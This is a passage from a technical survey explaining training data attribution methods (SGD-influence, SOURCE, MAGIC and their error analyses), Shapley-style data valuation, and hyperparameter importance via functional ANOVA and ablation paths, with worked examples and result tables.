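With a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the effect by 0.9. About 35% of the effect remains after ten steps (0.9¹⁰), and about 0.5% after fifty. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, 99% remains after ten steps. Where the loss curves downwards, the factor is greater than one and the effect grows. A curvature of −1 would multiply it by 2.6 in ten steps.

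When the 10 comes first in the invented run, the formula gives 0.5 × (−10) × 0.5³ = −0.625, which is exact because the curvature never changes. TracIn omits the later factors and uses the test gradient from the time of the step, whereas SGD-influence uses the one from the end of training.

One backward pass through the run can score every training example. Hara and colleagues start with the test gradient at the final step and move back one step at a time. At each step they take the dot product of the current vector with the gradient of each example in the batch, then multiply the vector by (I − ηH), where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the loss. This requires only Hessian-vector products, so they never have to form the full Hessian.

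The method can be used before training reaches a minimum, but it requires the parameters from every step. At four bytes per parameter, each copy of a billion-parameter model takes four gigabytes, so 100,000 steps would fill 400 terabytes. Researchers working with large models have sometimes limited the calculation to the last pass through the data, which misses the effect of removing an example from earlier passes. Hara and colleagues' error bound for deep networks is also weak, because it grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

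### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces SOURCE, a method intermediate between SGD-influence and influence functions. SOURCE divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically constant within each one. This lets it replace the long product of factors with a formula similar to an influence function. The paper's experiments used six checkpoints.

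A case with one parameter shows the connection. Suppose an example contributes the same gradient g at each of K steps, with constant curvature c. The early contributions have shrunk more than the late ones, and their sum at the end is

ηg × [1 + (1 − ηc) + (1 − ηc)² + …] = (g/c) × [1 − (1 − ηc)^K]

As K grows, the term in brackets approaches 1, and the sum approaches the influence-function estimate, g/c. With c = 1, η = 0.1 and ten steps, the sum is 0.65g, fairly close to its limit of g. With c = 0.01, the sum is about g, while the influence function gives 100g. The sum is much smaller because a short run can't move the parameters far in a nearly flat direction. Damping also reduces such large estimates, but it uses a constant that the researcher chooses, whereas here the reduction depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

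SOURCE can handle separate training stages and different optimizers. The paper reports that it predicts the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not reached a minimum in training. But it assumes that the gradients and curvature within a segment are stable and, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes, independent of each other.

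### MAGIC: exact differentiation through training

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, calculates the derivative of the final performance measure with respect to the weight of every training example, without approximating the curvature or the optimizer. This is a *metagradient*, a derivative of performance with respect to a choice made before training. The same calculation can apply to other choices, such as the learning rate.

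To compute the metagradient, MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY. It treats training as a sequence of states, each consisting of the parameters and whatever the optimizer remembers, such as AdamW's running averages. REPLAY then works backwards:

- It computes how the measure responds to a small change in the final state.
- It loads the previous state and its batch, and computes how the weight of each example in the batch affected the measure through that step.
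- It computes how the measure responds to a change in the previous state, and carries this sensitivity one step further back.
- At the start of the run, it adds up each example's contributions from all the steps.

REPLAY avoids the storage problem by keeping only a few states and recomputing the others as needed. The number of stored states grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps. In practice, one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or 15 minutes on a single processor for CIFAR-10.

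The derivative is only useful if training is *smooth*, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Standard training often isn't smooth. AdamW divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, v, and the square root function is very steep near zero. At v = 10⁻¹² its slope is 500,000. Adding 10⁻⁶ to v before taking the root reduces the slope to about 500. Another remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and trace effects only through the later steps, but this doesn't measure the effects of the early data.

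In the main tests, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained with all randomness fixed, and compared the losses MAGIC predicted with the actual losses. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the average rank correlation (the LDS) was 0.96, against 0.25 for the best existing method. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the estimates from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

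Testing on a single model somewhat disadvantages TRAK, which estimates an average over many models. MAGIC's accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, because a linear approximation has some error even when the derivative is exact.

Each test measure requires its own metagradient. Average test loss is a single measure, so explaining a change in it takes one replay, but explaining 500 test items separately takes 500. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by using the linearity of differentiation. If REPLAY starts from a weighted combination of several items' gradients, it returns the same combination of their influence scores. The method estimates the scores for every item from a limited number of such measurements, with an additional forward pass for each measurement.

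The best combinations depend on the purpose. The MAGE version minimises the total squared error in the scores, so items with large scores dominate. The SPELL version gives all items equal importance and is designed to achieve a high LDS. The table shows the LDS for 500 test items after removing 1% of the data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

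| Method | Replays | CIFAR-10 | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Random combinations | 100 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the replays therefore preserves about half of MAGIC's accuracy. Chen and colleagues also evaluated MAGIC itself more fully, averaging over ten seeds on CIFAR-10. Its LDS there was 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5%. On TinyStories, it stayed above 0.99.

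### Where the errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, divide the errors of these methods into three kinds. Some arise because the formula describes a different training procedure from the one the developers used. Others come from approximations in the formula, mainly the first-order estimate. The rest come from rounding and from processors that do not give identical results each time, and these errors also affect retraining.

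The most important mismatch is that SGD-influence and TracIn start from the SGD update, but developers apply them to models trained with AdamW. Removing an example under SGD takes its gradient out of one update, while under AdamW it also changes the running averages, including the one in the update's denominator, and so alters later updates nonlinearly. Deng and colleagues derived *AdamW-influence*, which tracks the removal's effect on the parameters and both running averages together.

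They then tested both formulas on models trained with AdamW. For each of many training examples, they reran training with that example removed from a single step and everything else the same. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
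| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

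Matching the optimizer improves the correlation in every row, but the method still performs poorly at high learning rates. The largest proportional gain is only from 0.015 to 0.090. A higher learning rate means larger steps, which make the first-order estimate less accurate, and the errors accumulate over later steps. In the digit experiments, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates for examples used near the end of training.

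A team could therefore get poor data attributions just because it trained with a high learning rate. As a partial safeguard, Deng and colleagues give a formula that estimates the error for each example from the original run. On the digit models, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. When they used attribution scores to choose training data, looking only a few steps ahead often worked as well as following the whole run. On the digits, the best number of steps to look ahead rose from 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻² to 25 at 10⁻⁴.

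These correlations are not comparable with MAGIC's. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, and they predict the effect of one example at one step, which is far smaller than the effect of removing 1% of the data.

### A test on models learning arithmetic

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested whether MAGIC still works over a long run in which a model acquires a new skill. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch. Half of the data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic, in four families:

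- *Worked examples* set out a problem and its solution step by step, in the format of the test.
- *Primitive facts* state single operations, such as 88 × 2 = 176.
- *Verbal procedures* describe a calculation in words.
- *Code traces* write it as a short program.

The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test had 200 problems of the missing type, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. The larger model eventually solved all 200, and models trained without arithmetic solved none.

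Attribution over the full run failed. In the 86-million-parameter model, the sensitivity that REPLAY carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% at each step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, but single-precision numbers can only reach about 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Lee and colleagues then clipped the sensitivity during the backward pass, which made every score finite but not accurate. The LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, and with only 12 retraining subsets per seed, neither value was distinguishable from zero. Adding a larger constant inside AdamW's square root did not solve the problem either, because the model then failed to learn arithmetic at all.

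Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model that solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the test problems. They trained each for 100 more steps on new data and attributed only those steps. They scored blocks of 512 tokens and checked the scores by retraining without random sets of 1% of the blocks. The median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the window that started from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems. On the smaller model, accuracy fell sharply as the window got longer. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400.

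Lee and colleagues compared MAGIC with a simple product of gradients at the starting checkpoint, which is similar to TracIn with one checkpoint. In the windows where they compared both methods, MAGIC achieved an LDS between 0.57 and 0.99, while the gradient product achieved between −0.08 and 0.21 on the same retraining results. Following the updates made a large difference even over 100 steps or fewer. The researchers also hoped to test SOURCE, but it exceeded their 24-hour limit before finishing its first segment.

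The window scores cover less than scores for the full run would. Each window is a branch trained with larger batches and a different learning rate, so its scores do not describe the steps of the original training. The scores also explain only small changes in loss, since the number of problems solved barely changed within a window. They cannot measure what earlier data contributed. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues first trained one small model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model that started with code solved 130 problems and the other solved 26. Attribution within the arithmetic phase was nearly perfect for both (LDS above 0.99), but it could not trace this difference to the code.

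The block rankings did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues scored identical blocks in windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping, the rank correlation between the scores was at most 0.09. Across seeds it was between 0 and 0.08. A block that strongly helped one run was therefore about as likely as any other to help the next, so a developer could not use the ranking to decide which blocks to delete before retraining with a new seed. Averaging the scores over runs might reveal a stable ranking, but would take many runs. If individual runs correlated at 0.09, two separate averages of 100 runs would correlate at about 0.9, by the standard formula for the reliability of averages.

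Patterns at the level of whole families did carry over. As the skill appeared in the larger model, worked examples and primitive facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and they were almost as over-represented among the most harmful 5%. Their average score was close to zero, so the pattern shows which data the model is sensitive to, but not whether a family helps on balance.

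To measure the benefit directly, Lee and colleagues returned to the checkpoint that solved 17 problems, removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks, and trained on the rest for eight passes. They used three seeds for each choice of blocks to remove.

| Blocks removed | Problems solved (of 200) | Over-representation in most helpful 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 | 2.64 |
| Primitive facts | 126 | 2.14 |
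| Code traces | 139 | 1.39 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 | 1.21 |
| Random selection | 148 | |
| Web text | 163 | 0.16 |

The four arithmetic families rank in the same order by harm from removal as by over-representation. With only four families, chance would produce a perfect match one time in 24, and over-representation among the most *harmful* blocks gives the same order. The gain from removing web text is hard to interpret because the removal raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%. Removing an arithmetic family lowered that share to 43%, which may explain part of the drop of 22 problems solved when primitive facts were removed. The lower share can hardly explain the complete failure without worked examples, since removing code traces or verbal procedures lowered it equally and reduced the number of problems solved by only 4 to 9. But worked examples were also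 the only family in the test's format, so removing them may have harmed the model's ability to handle the format as well as its arithmetic.

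## How do data-valuation methods divide performance among the training data?

*Data valuation* gives each training example, or each source of data, a share of the performance gained from all the data. In its standard form, the shares add up to the total. Removing parts of the training set one at a time does not show how much each part contributed to that total. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the losses from removing each of the four families, measured against random removal, add up to 183 solved problems, although the comparison models solved only 148.

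Much of the early work concerned how to pay people for their data. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) describes a clinical trial at Stanford Hospital in which patients upload encrypted medical records. A buyer trains a model on some of the records and pays a sum, which the patients share. The calculation that divides the payment can also explain a change in performance. If a new model is trained on an old model's data plus three more datasets, the calculation divides the difference between the two models' scores among those three datasets.

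### The Shapley value

The usual way to calculate the shares comes from game theory. Let U(S) be the performance of a model trained on a set of items S. An item's *marginal contribution* to S is the change in performance when the item joins, which depends on what S already contains. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed adding the items one at a time in every possible order and averaging each item's marginal contributions. This average is the item's *Shapley value*. An equivalent formula uses subsets instead of orders:

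φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S of the other n − 1 items, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. The formula averages the marginal contributions at each size, then averages over the sizes. It is the only one that meets four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the total gain in performance.
- *Symmetry*: two items that always make the same difference, whatever other data is present, get the same share. Exact duplicates are the clearest case.
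- *Null player*: an item that never changes performance gets nothing.
- *Linearity*: if the performance measure is a sum, so are the shares. An example's value for a whole test set is then the sum of its values for the individual test questions.

A hypothetical model can be trained on three sources of data, A, B and C. A and B are duplicates, so training on either or both adds 20 points in total. C always adds 10 points.

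| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Leave-one-out effect** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A team that wants to drop one source to save storage needs the leave-one-out effects, which correctly show that dropping A does not lower performance. These effects would be a poor basis for paying the suppliers, because A and B would get nothing even though the model would lose two-thirds of its performance if both were removed. The Shapley value gives each source 10 of the 20 points, but A's value does not predict the effect of any removal, because removing A lowers performance by 0 points if B is present and by 20 if it isn't.

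Shapley values also depend on how the data is divided into items. If A's owner submitted a second copy under another name, there would be three identical sources with 6.7 points each. The owner's total would rise from 10 to 13.3 and B's would fall to 6.7, although the model would be no better.

### Data Shapley: estimating the values by sampling

An exact calculation requires a model for every subset of the data. That means 8 subsets for three items, 1,024 for ten, and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, introduced *Data Shapley*, which applies the Shapley value to training data and estimates it by sampling:

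- Put the items in a random order.
- Add them one at a time, retrain after each addition, and credit each item with the change in performance.
- Once performance is within a small tolerance of the score with all the data, stop retraining and credit the remaining items with zero.
- Repeat with new orders until each item's average credit settles.

This still takes a lot of computation. Jia and colleagues quote a bound under which about 53,000 orders guarantee errors below 0.01 with 95% confidence, for 1,000 training examples whose marginal contributions span a range of 1. Without early stopping, that would take about 53 million training runs. The bound covers the worst case, and fewer orders often suffice, but researchers have mostly used the method on small models.

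Ghorbani and Zou tested whether low values identify mislabelled examples. They inspected the training data of three models, starting with the lowest-valued examples, and found the mislabelled ones sooner than with leave-one-out scores. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for logistic regression but performed similarly to random inspection for the other two models.

### Variants that reduce noise

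Data Shapley gives equal weight to every subset size, including large subsets, where adding one more example makes almost no difference. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, show that this can hide useful information. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of examples in datasets of 200 and measured the examples' marginal contributions at each subset size. In small subsets, mislabelled examples contributed clearly less than correct ones. In subsets of more than 150, the contributions of the two groups were indistinguishable on all four datasets shown.

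*Beta Shapley* therefore gives small subsets more weight. Two parameters set the weights. One choice recovers Data Shapley, and others come close to leave-one-out. The method drops the efficiency condition, so the values no longer have to add up to the total. Kwon and Zou argue that this doesn't matter for finding bad data, which requires only a ranking. Dividing a payment or a fall in accuracy, however, requires values that add up to the total. Methods that keep the other three conditions, including leave-one-out, are called *semivalues*.

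*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) is a semivalue designed to withstand seed noise. It averages an item's marginal contributions, weighting every subset equally. In the example above, this also gives 10 to each source. With a third copy of A, however, each copy would get 5, because only a quarter of the subsets contain neither of the other two copies. The four values would add up to 25, although the total gain is still 30.

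Wang and Jia compare methods by their *safety margin*, the smallest disturbance to the performance scores that could reverse the ranking of two clearly different items. They prove that Banzhaf has the largest margin of any semivalue. Noise does the most harm when it affects heavily weighted subsets, so Banzhaf's equal weights protect best against the worst case.

Banzhaf values are also easier to estimate. Researchers train models on random subsets that each include any given example with probability one-half. An example's value is the average performance of the models trained with it, minus the average of those trained without it. Every run therefore helps estimate the value of every example.

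To test stability, Wang and Jia valued CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in the training seeds. The rankings from different runs were almost unrelated for leave-one-out (average rank correlation 0.001) and Data Shapley (0.038), but similar for Data Banzhaf (0.856).

But a stable ranking isn't necessarily useful. Wang and Jia also mislabelled 10% of the examples in 13 datasets, then flagged the 10% with the lowest values as mislabelled. Random flagging would be right 10% of the time. On CIFAR-10, Banzhaf was right for 22% of the flagged images, against 15% for Data Shapley and 9% for leave-one-out. Banzhaf was the best method on only 6 of the 13 datasets. It did better when the values were used to decide how often to train on each example, coming first or tying for first on 11 of the 13.

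### Exact values for nearest-neighbour models

Computing Shapley values requires no retraining for a *K-nearest-neighbour* classifier, a simple model that labels a new item by a vote among the K training examples most similar to it. Jia and colleagues showed that computing the exact values for all the training examples takes only about as long as sorting the examples by distance. They tested their algorithms on up to 10 million examples.

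The case with one neighbour shows why. The method sorts the N training examples by distance from a test item and assigns values from the farthest to the nearest. The farthest example gets 1/N if its label is correct for the test item, and 0 if not. Each other example, in position i counting from the nearest, gets the same value as the next one farther out if both labels are correct or both are wrong. Otherwise its value is 1/i higher if its own label is correct, and 1/i lower if its own label is wrong. For three examples labelled correctly, wrongly and correctly, from nearest to farthest, the values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. They add up to 1 because the classifier gets the test item right.

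In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, Wang and Jia (2023) revised the performance measure to better reflect nearest-neighbor classifiers, which made the detection of mislabelled data more accurate on most datasets. Researchers have also used simple models as stand-ins for larger ones. The resulting values describe how the simple model learns, and the larger one may rely on different examples.

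### In-Run Data Shapley

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by dividing up the progress at each step of a single run. Each step is treated as a small Shapley problem among the examples in the batch, where the value of a subset is how much the validation loss would have fallen if the update had used only that subset. Because Shapley values are linear, an example's values at each step sum to its value for the whole run.

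With a first-order approximation, an example's value at a step is the same gradient product that TracIn uses. The second-order version adds a correction for the other examples in the batch:

value of z at one step ≈ η g_valᵀ g_z − (η²/2) g_zᵀ H (sum of gradients in the batch)

Here H is the Hessian of the validation loss. Suppose the model has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0, the validation example is the number 4, and the batch holds two copies of an example that each move θ by 1. The loss, half the squared error, falls from 8 to 2. The first-order values are 4 each and add up to 8, which is 2 more than the true fall of 6. The second-order values are 3 each and add up to exactly 6.

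The calculation needs little extra time because it never forms each example's gradient separately. In a linear layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients equals the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their output gradients, and training already computes those inputs and output gradients. In tests on GPT-2, the first-order version ran almost as fast as ordinary training, and the second-order version took about twice as long.

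Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text that its creators had already filtered. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values. A new model trained without these texts needed about 25% fewer steps to reach a test loss of 3.75. Removing texts with negative influence-function scores instead also helped, but slightly less. This is direct evidence that the values can help select training data, at least for a small model. Some of the removed texts were noisy, but others may just have covered different subjects from the validation data.

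Values also changed during training. For a validation text about mathematics, the values of general web pages were positive in the first few steps, then turned negative, and finally approached zero. Scientific papers from arXiv received far more value than their share of the data would suggest.

Another experiment used a story that covered a similar topic to a Wikipedia text in the training data but shared almost no words with it. Of about 320,000 training texts, the Wikipedia text ranked 142nd on average by second-order value, 292nd by influence function and 20,917th by word overlap. Wang, Mittal and colleagues argue that the owners of such texts deserve compensation even when a model does not copy the texts. However, the experiment tested only whether the scores find related text, and the researchers did not retrain the model without that text.

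Unlike Data Shapley values, which average over models, in-run values describe one model. They do not predict how that model would have turned out with less data, because each step starts from the parameters of the actual run. Like TracIn scores, they do not account for how later steps may undo or amplify an earlier one. The method also requires the validation data during training, and its fast calculation assumes SGD. Wang, Mittal and colleagues used SGD as a stand-in for Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses this limitation.

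### Datamodels: predicting the result for any subset

Datamodels start from the same kind of retraining runs but are meant to predict the output of a model trained on a new subset of the data. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train many models on random subsets and record each model's output on one test item. They then fit a linear regression that predicts this output from a list of ones and zeros marking which training examples were present. The regression weights need not add up to the total performance.

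To test the predictions on CIFAR-10, Ilyas, Park and colleagues drew new subsets, each with half the training images, trained 100 models on each subset and averaged their outputs. The predictions matched these averages almost perfectly. This test compares the predictions with the results of retraining, which a search for mislabelled examples does not do, but it covers only subsets of that size and averages over seeds.

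Datamodels are closely related to Banzhaf values. If each item is present with a probability of one-half, independently of the rest, its regression weight is the average output with the item minus the average without it. In the example with duplicates, the weights are 10 for each source and the constant is 5. The regression predicts 25 points for A and B together and 25 for A and C, but the true figures are 20 and 30. It is wrong by 5 points on all eight subsets, because a sum of separate weights cannot express that B adds nothing once A is present. Datamodels' accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that such interactions were small there.

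### Do high values identify the best training set?

Practitioners often keep the examples with the highest data values. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can work no better than choosing at random. One of its examples has the same structure as the duplicates above. In that case the Shapley values are 10, 10 and 10, just as they would be if three unrelated sources each added 10 points. Every pair of unrelated sources is worth 20 points. With the duplicates, A and C are worth 30 and A and B only 20, but the three values are equal, so they give no reason to prefer A and C.

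Their general result is that, in the worst case, any rule that uses only Shapley values to choose which of two datasets would train the better model does no better than a coin toss. A set of n data points has 2ⁿ − 1 performance figures, one for every non-empty subset, but only n Shapley values. For any two datasets, the same Shapley values are therefore compatible with either one being better. The result also applies to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

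The proof allows any pattern of performance, including patterns no real model would produce. Wang, Yang and colleagues also identify a realistic case in which selection works. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers performance, whatever the other data, the clean examples have the highest values and choosing them is optimal. Their experiments with logistic regression fit this account. On clean datasets, the highest-valued examples did slightly better or worse than an average random subset. When the researchers flipped many labels, the selected subsets came close to or beat the best of 50,000 random ones.

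*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) accepts this criticism and proposes a remedy called NASH. The paper argues that the problem is summing the values over the whole test set, which hides what each example is good for. NASH keeps a separate value for every validation question. It then chooses examples one at a time, giving diminishing credit for questions that the chosen data already covers.

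Suppose the 20 points in the example are 20 questions that A and B both teach, and C teaches 10 others. A and B are each worth half a point on each of their 20 questions, and C is worth one point on each of its 10. NASH would choose A first. B would then add value only on questions where A already has credit, so NASH would choose C next and find the best pair. Keeping a separate value for each question takes almost no extra computation, because the validation score is already an average over questions.

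Tian and colleagues report that NASH beat random choice and ordinary Data Shapley at every subset size they tried, for logistic regression and fine-tuned language models with up to 7 billion parameters. When they added wrong labels, Data Shapley improved relative to random choice, as Wang, Yang and colleagues would predict, but NASH still did better. The main experiments measured validation accuracy, which NASH is designed to maximise, so its advantage on new data may be smaller.

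### Valuing whole sources, and reading a low value

Developers usually choose between datasets rather than single documents, and there are far fewer datasets to value. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) values whole preference datasets, which record which of two answers people prefer and which developers use to adjust a language model's behaviour. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes estimating the values of data sources from 64 random orderings of the sources, using proxy models in place of the full model and reusing stored results when a subset comes up again. With ten sources, this takes at most 640 training runs.

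Sampling error can still be considerable with 64 orders. In the example with duplicates, A's marginal contribution is either 0 or 20, so an estimate from 64 orders would have a standard error of 1.25 points on a value of 10. Seed noise adds to this error, and reusing a stored result repeats the noise in that result. A source's value also depends on which part of its data the buyer receives. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) points out that earlier methods do not estimate how much a provider's value would vary from one sample of its data to the next. A difference of a point or two between suppliers may therefore be due to chance.

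Even an exact value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training set, as Ghorbani and Zou stress. An accurate document with a hundred copies has a low value because the copies share the credit, so a low value does not always indicate error or manipulation.

Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre received a clearly negative value. Across all the centres, age was the strongest predictor, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly. They hypothesize that Nottingham's patients differed from the general population, so correct records from there made the model worse at predicting cases elsewhere.

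## How is a change in performance attributed to hyperparameters?

A training run has far fewer hyperparameters than training examples, and developers may change only two or three hyperparameters between models. They can therefore measure the effect of each change by retraining, which is rarely feasible for individual examples. Developers can remove an example from the training data, but they can only replace one learning rate with another, because no model trains without one. A hyperparameter also affects the whole run. The learning rate, for instance, scales every update, so its effect often depends on the batch size and other settings.

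### Functional ANOVA

*Functional ANOVA* (short for analysis of variance) measures how much of the variation in performance across many configurations comes from each hyperparameter. A *configuration* is a complete set of hyperparameter values. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, made the calculation fast enough for large numbers of hyperparameters, and found that a few of them usually account for most of the variation. The method has four steps:

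- Train models with many different configurations and record how well each performs.
- Fit a *surrogate model* that predicts the performance of untested configurations. The usual choice is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
- For each value of a hyperparameter, average the predicted performance over all values of the other hyperparameters.
- Calculate the variance of these averages. Then do the same for pairs of hyperparameters, after subtracting their separate effects, and for larger groups if needed.

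The variances of all these parts add up to the total variance, so each part accounts for a percentage of it. An invented grid of accuracies for two learning rates and two batch sizes is small enough to work out these percentages by hand, without a surrogate.

| | Small batch | Large batch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low learning rate** | 80 | 78 | 79 |
| **High learning rate** | 70 | 60 | 65 |
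| **Average** | 75 | 69 | 72 |

The averages for the two learning rates are 7 points above and below the overall mean of 72, which gives a variance of 7², or 49. The averages for the two batch sizes are 3 points above and below it, which gives 9. Adding these separate effects to the mean gives predictions of 82, 76, 68 and 62 for the four configurations. Each prediction is wrong by 2 points, so the interaction has a variance of 2², or 4. The learning rate therefore accounts for 79% of the total variance of 62, batch size for 15% and their interaction for 6%.

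These shares describe the grid and do not identify the cause of a particular fall. If a team kept the low learning rate and switched to the large batch, accuracy would fall from 80 to 78. Batch size would have caused the whole fall, even though its share is only 15%.

The shares also depend on which values the grid includes. Suppose the team adds a third learning rate, so high that training fails and accuracy is 20 with either batch size. The learning rate's share then rises to 99% and the batch size's share falls below 1%, although the four original results have not changed.

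Garouani and Barhrhouj (2025) object in *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* that functional ANOVA does not show whether to raise or lower a hyperparameter. The percentages don't show this, but the averages used to compute them do. In the grid, the low learning rate averages 79 and the high one 65.

### Which hyperparameters matter?

In the largest early study of this question, *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, van Rijn and Hutter (2018) applied functional ANOVA to 250,195 training runs on 100 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning experiments. They studied three older kinds of classifier, each with up to six hyperparameters, and required at least 150 runs for each dataset.

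A small number of hyperparameters explained most of the variation, and they were often the same ones from one dataset to the next:

- For support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary, the most important was gamma, which controls how locally the boundary can bend. Next came the setting that trades simplicity against fit.
- For random forests, they were the minimum number of examples in each final branch of a tree and the number of features considered at each split.
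- For AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees, the most important was the maximum depth of the trees, followed by the learning rate.

Van Rijn and Hutter checked these results by searching for good configurations while holding one hyperparameter at a fixed value. They repeated the search with different fixed values and averaged the results. Fixing the hyperparameters that functional ANOVA had ranked highest hurt performance the most.

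A high share does not mean that a hyperparameter needs tuning. The minimum branch size was important for random forests, but small values nearly always worked best, so a sensible default would have been enough. The shares also add up to 100% however small the total variation is, so a hyperparameter can account for 80% of the variation in a model whose accuracy hardly varies.

Klein and Hutter (2019), in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, needed no surrogate because they trained small neural networks with every configuration in their grid. The grid had 62,208 configurations of nine settings, including the learning rate, batch size and width of each layer. They trained each configuration with four seeds on each of four datasets.

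On a protein structure dataset, the initial learning rate had the highest share across the whole grid, but all the individual shares were small. A few combinations of settings produced enormous errors that dominated the variance. When Klein and Hutter analysed only the best 10% or 1% of configurations, other hyperparameters became important too. They argue that this gives a better picture of the configurations developers would actually consider.

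They also started from the best configuration and changed one setting at a time. The table shows some of the results.

| Setting | Change | Increase in test error |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 8 to 16 | 0.4% |
| Initial learning rate | 0.0005 to 0.001 | 0.7% |
| Width of second layer | 512 to 256 | 2.3% |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine to constant | 5.3% |
| Dropout in first layer | 0 to 0.3 | 7.1% |
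| Activation function in first layer | ReLU to tanh | 39.9% |

Dropout switches off random units during training, and the activation function transforms each unit's output. The learning rate ranked first across the grid but is close to the bottom here. The two results do not conflict, because doubling the learning rate is a small step in a grid whose highest value is 200 times the lowest. The smallest increases may also be partly due to chance, because the best of 62,208 configurations probably benefited from favourable random seeds, which makes its neighbours look slightly worse by comparison.

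### Ablation paths

To explain a particular change, a developer can start from the old configuration and switch hyperparameters to their new values one at a time, measuring performance after each switch. This sequence is called an *ablation path*. Fawcett and Hoos (2016) developed the method in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*.

Suppose a team in the invented example switches from the low learning rate and small batch to the high learning rate and large batch, and accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. How much of this 20-point drop is attributed to each hyperparameter depends on which one the team switches first.

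| Order | Loss attributed to learning rate | Loss attributed to batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate first | 10 | 10 |
| Batch size first | 18 | 2 |

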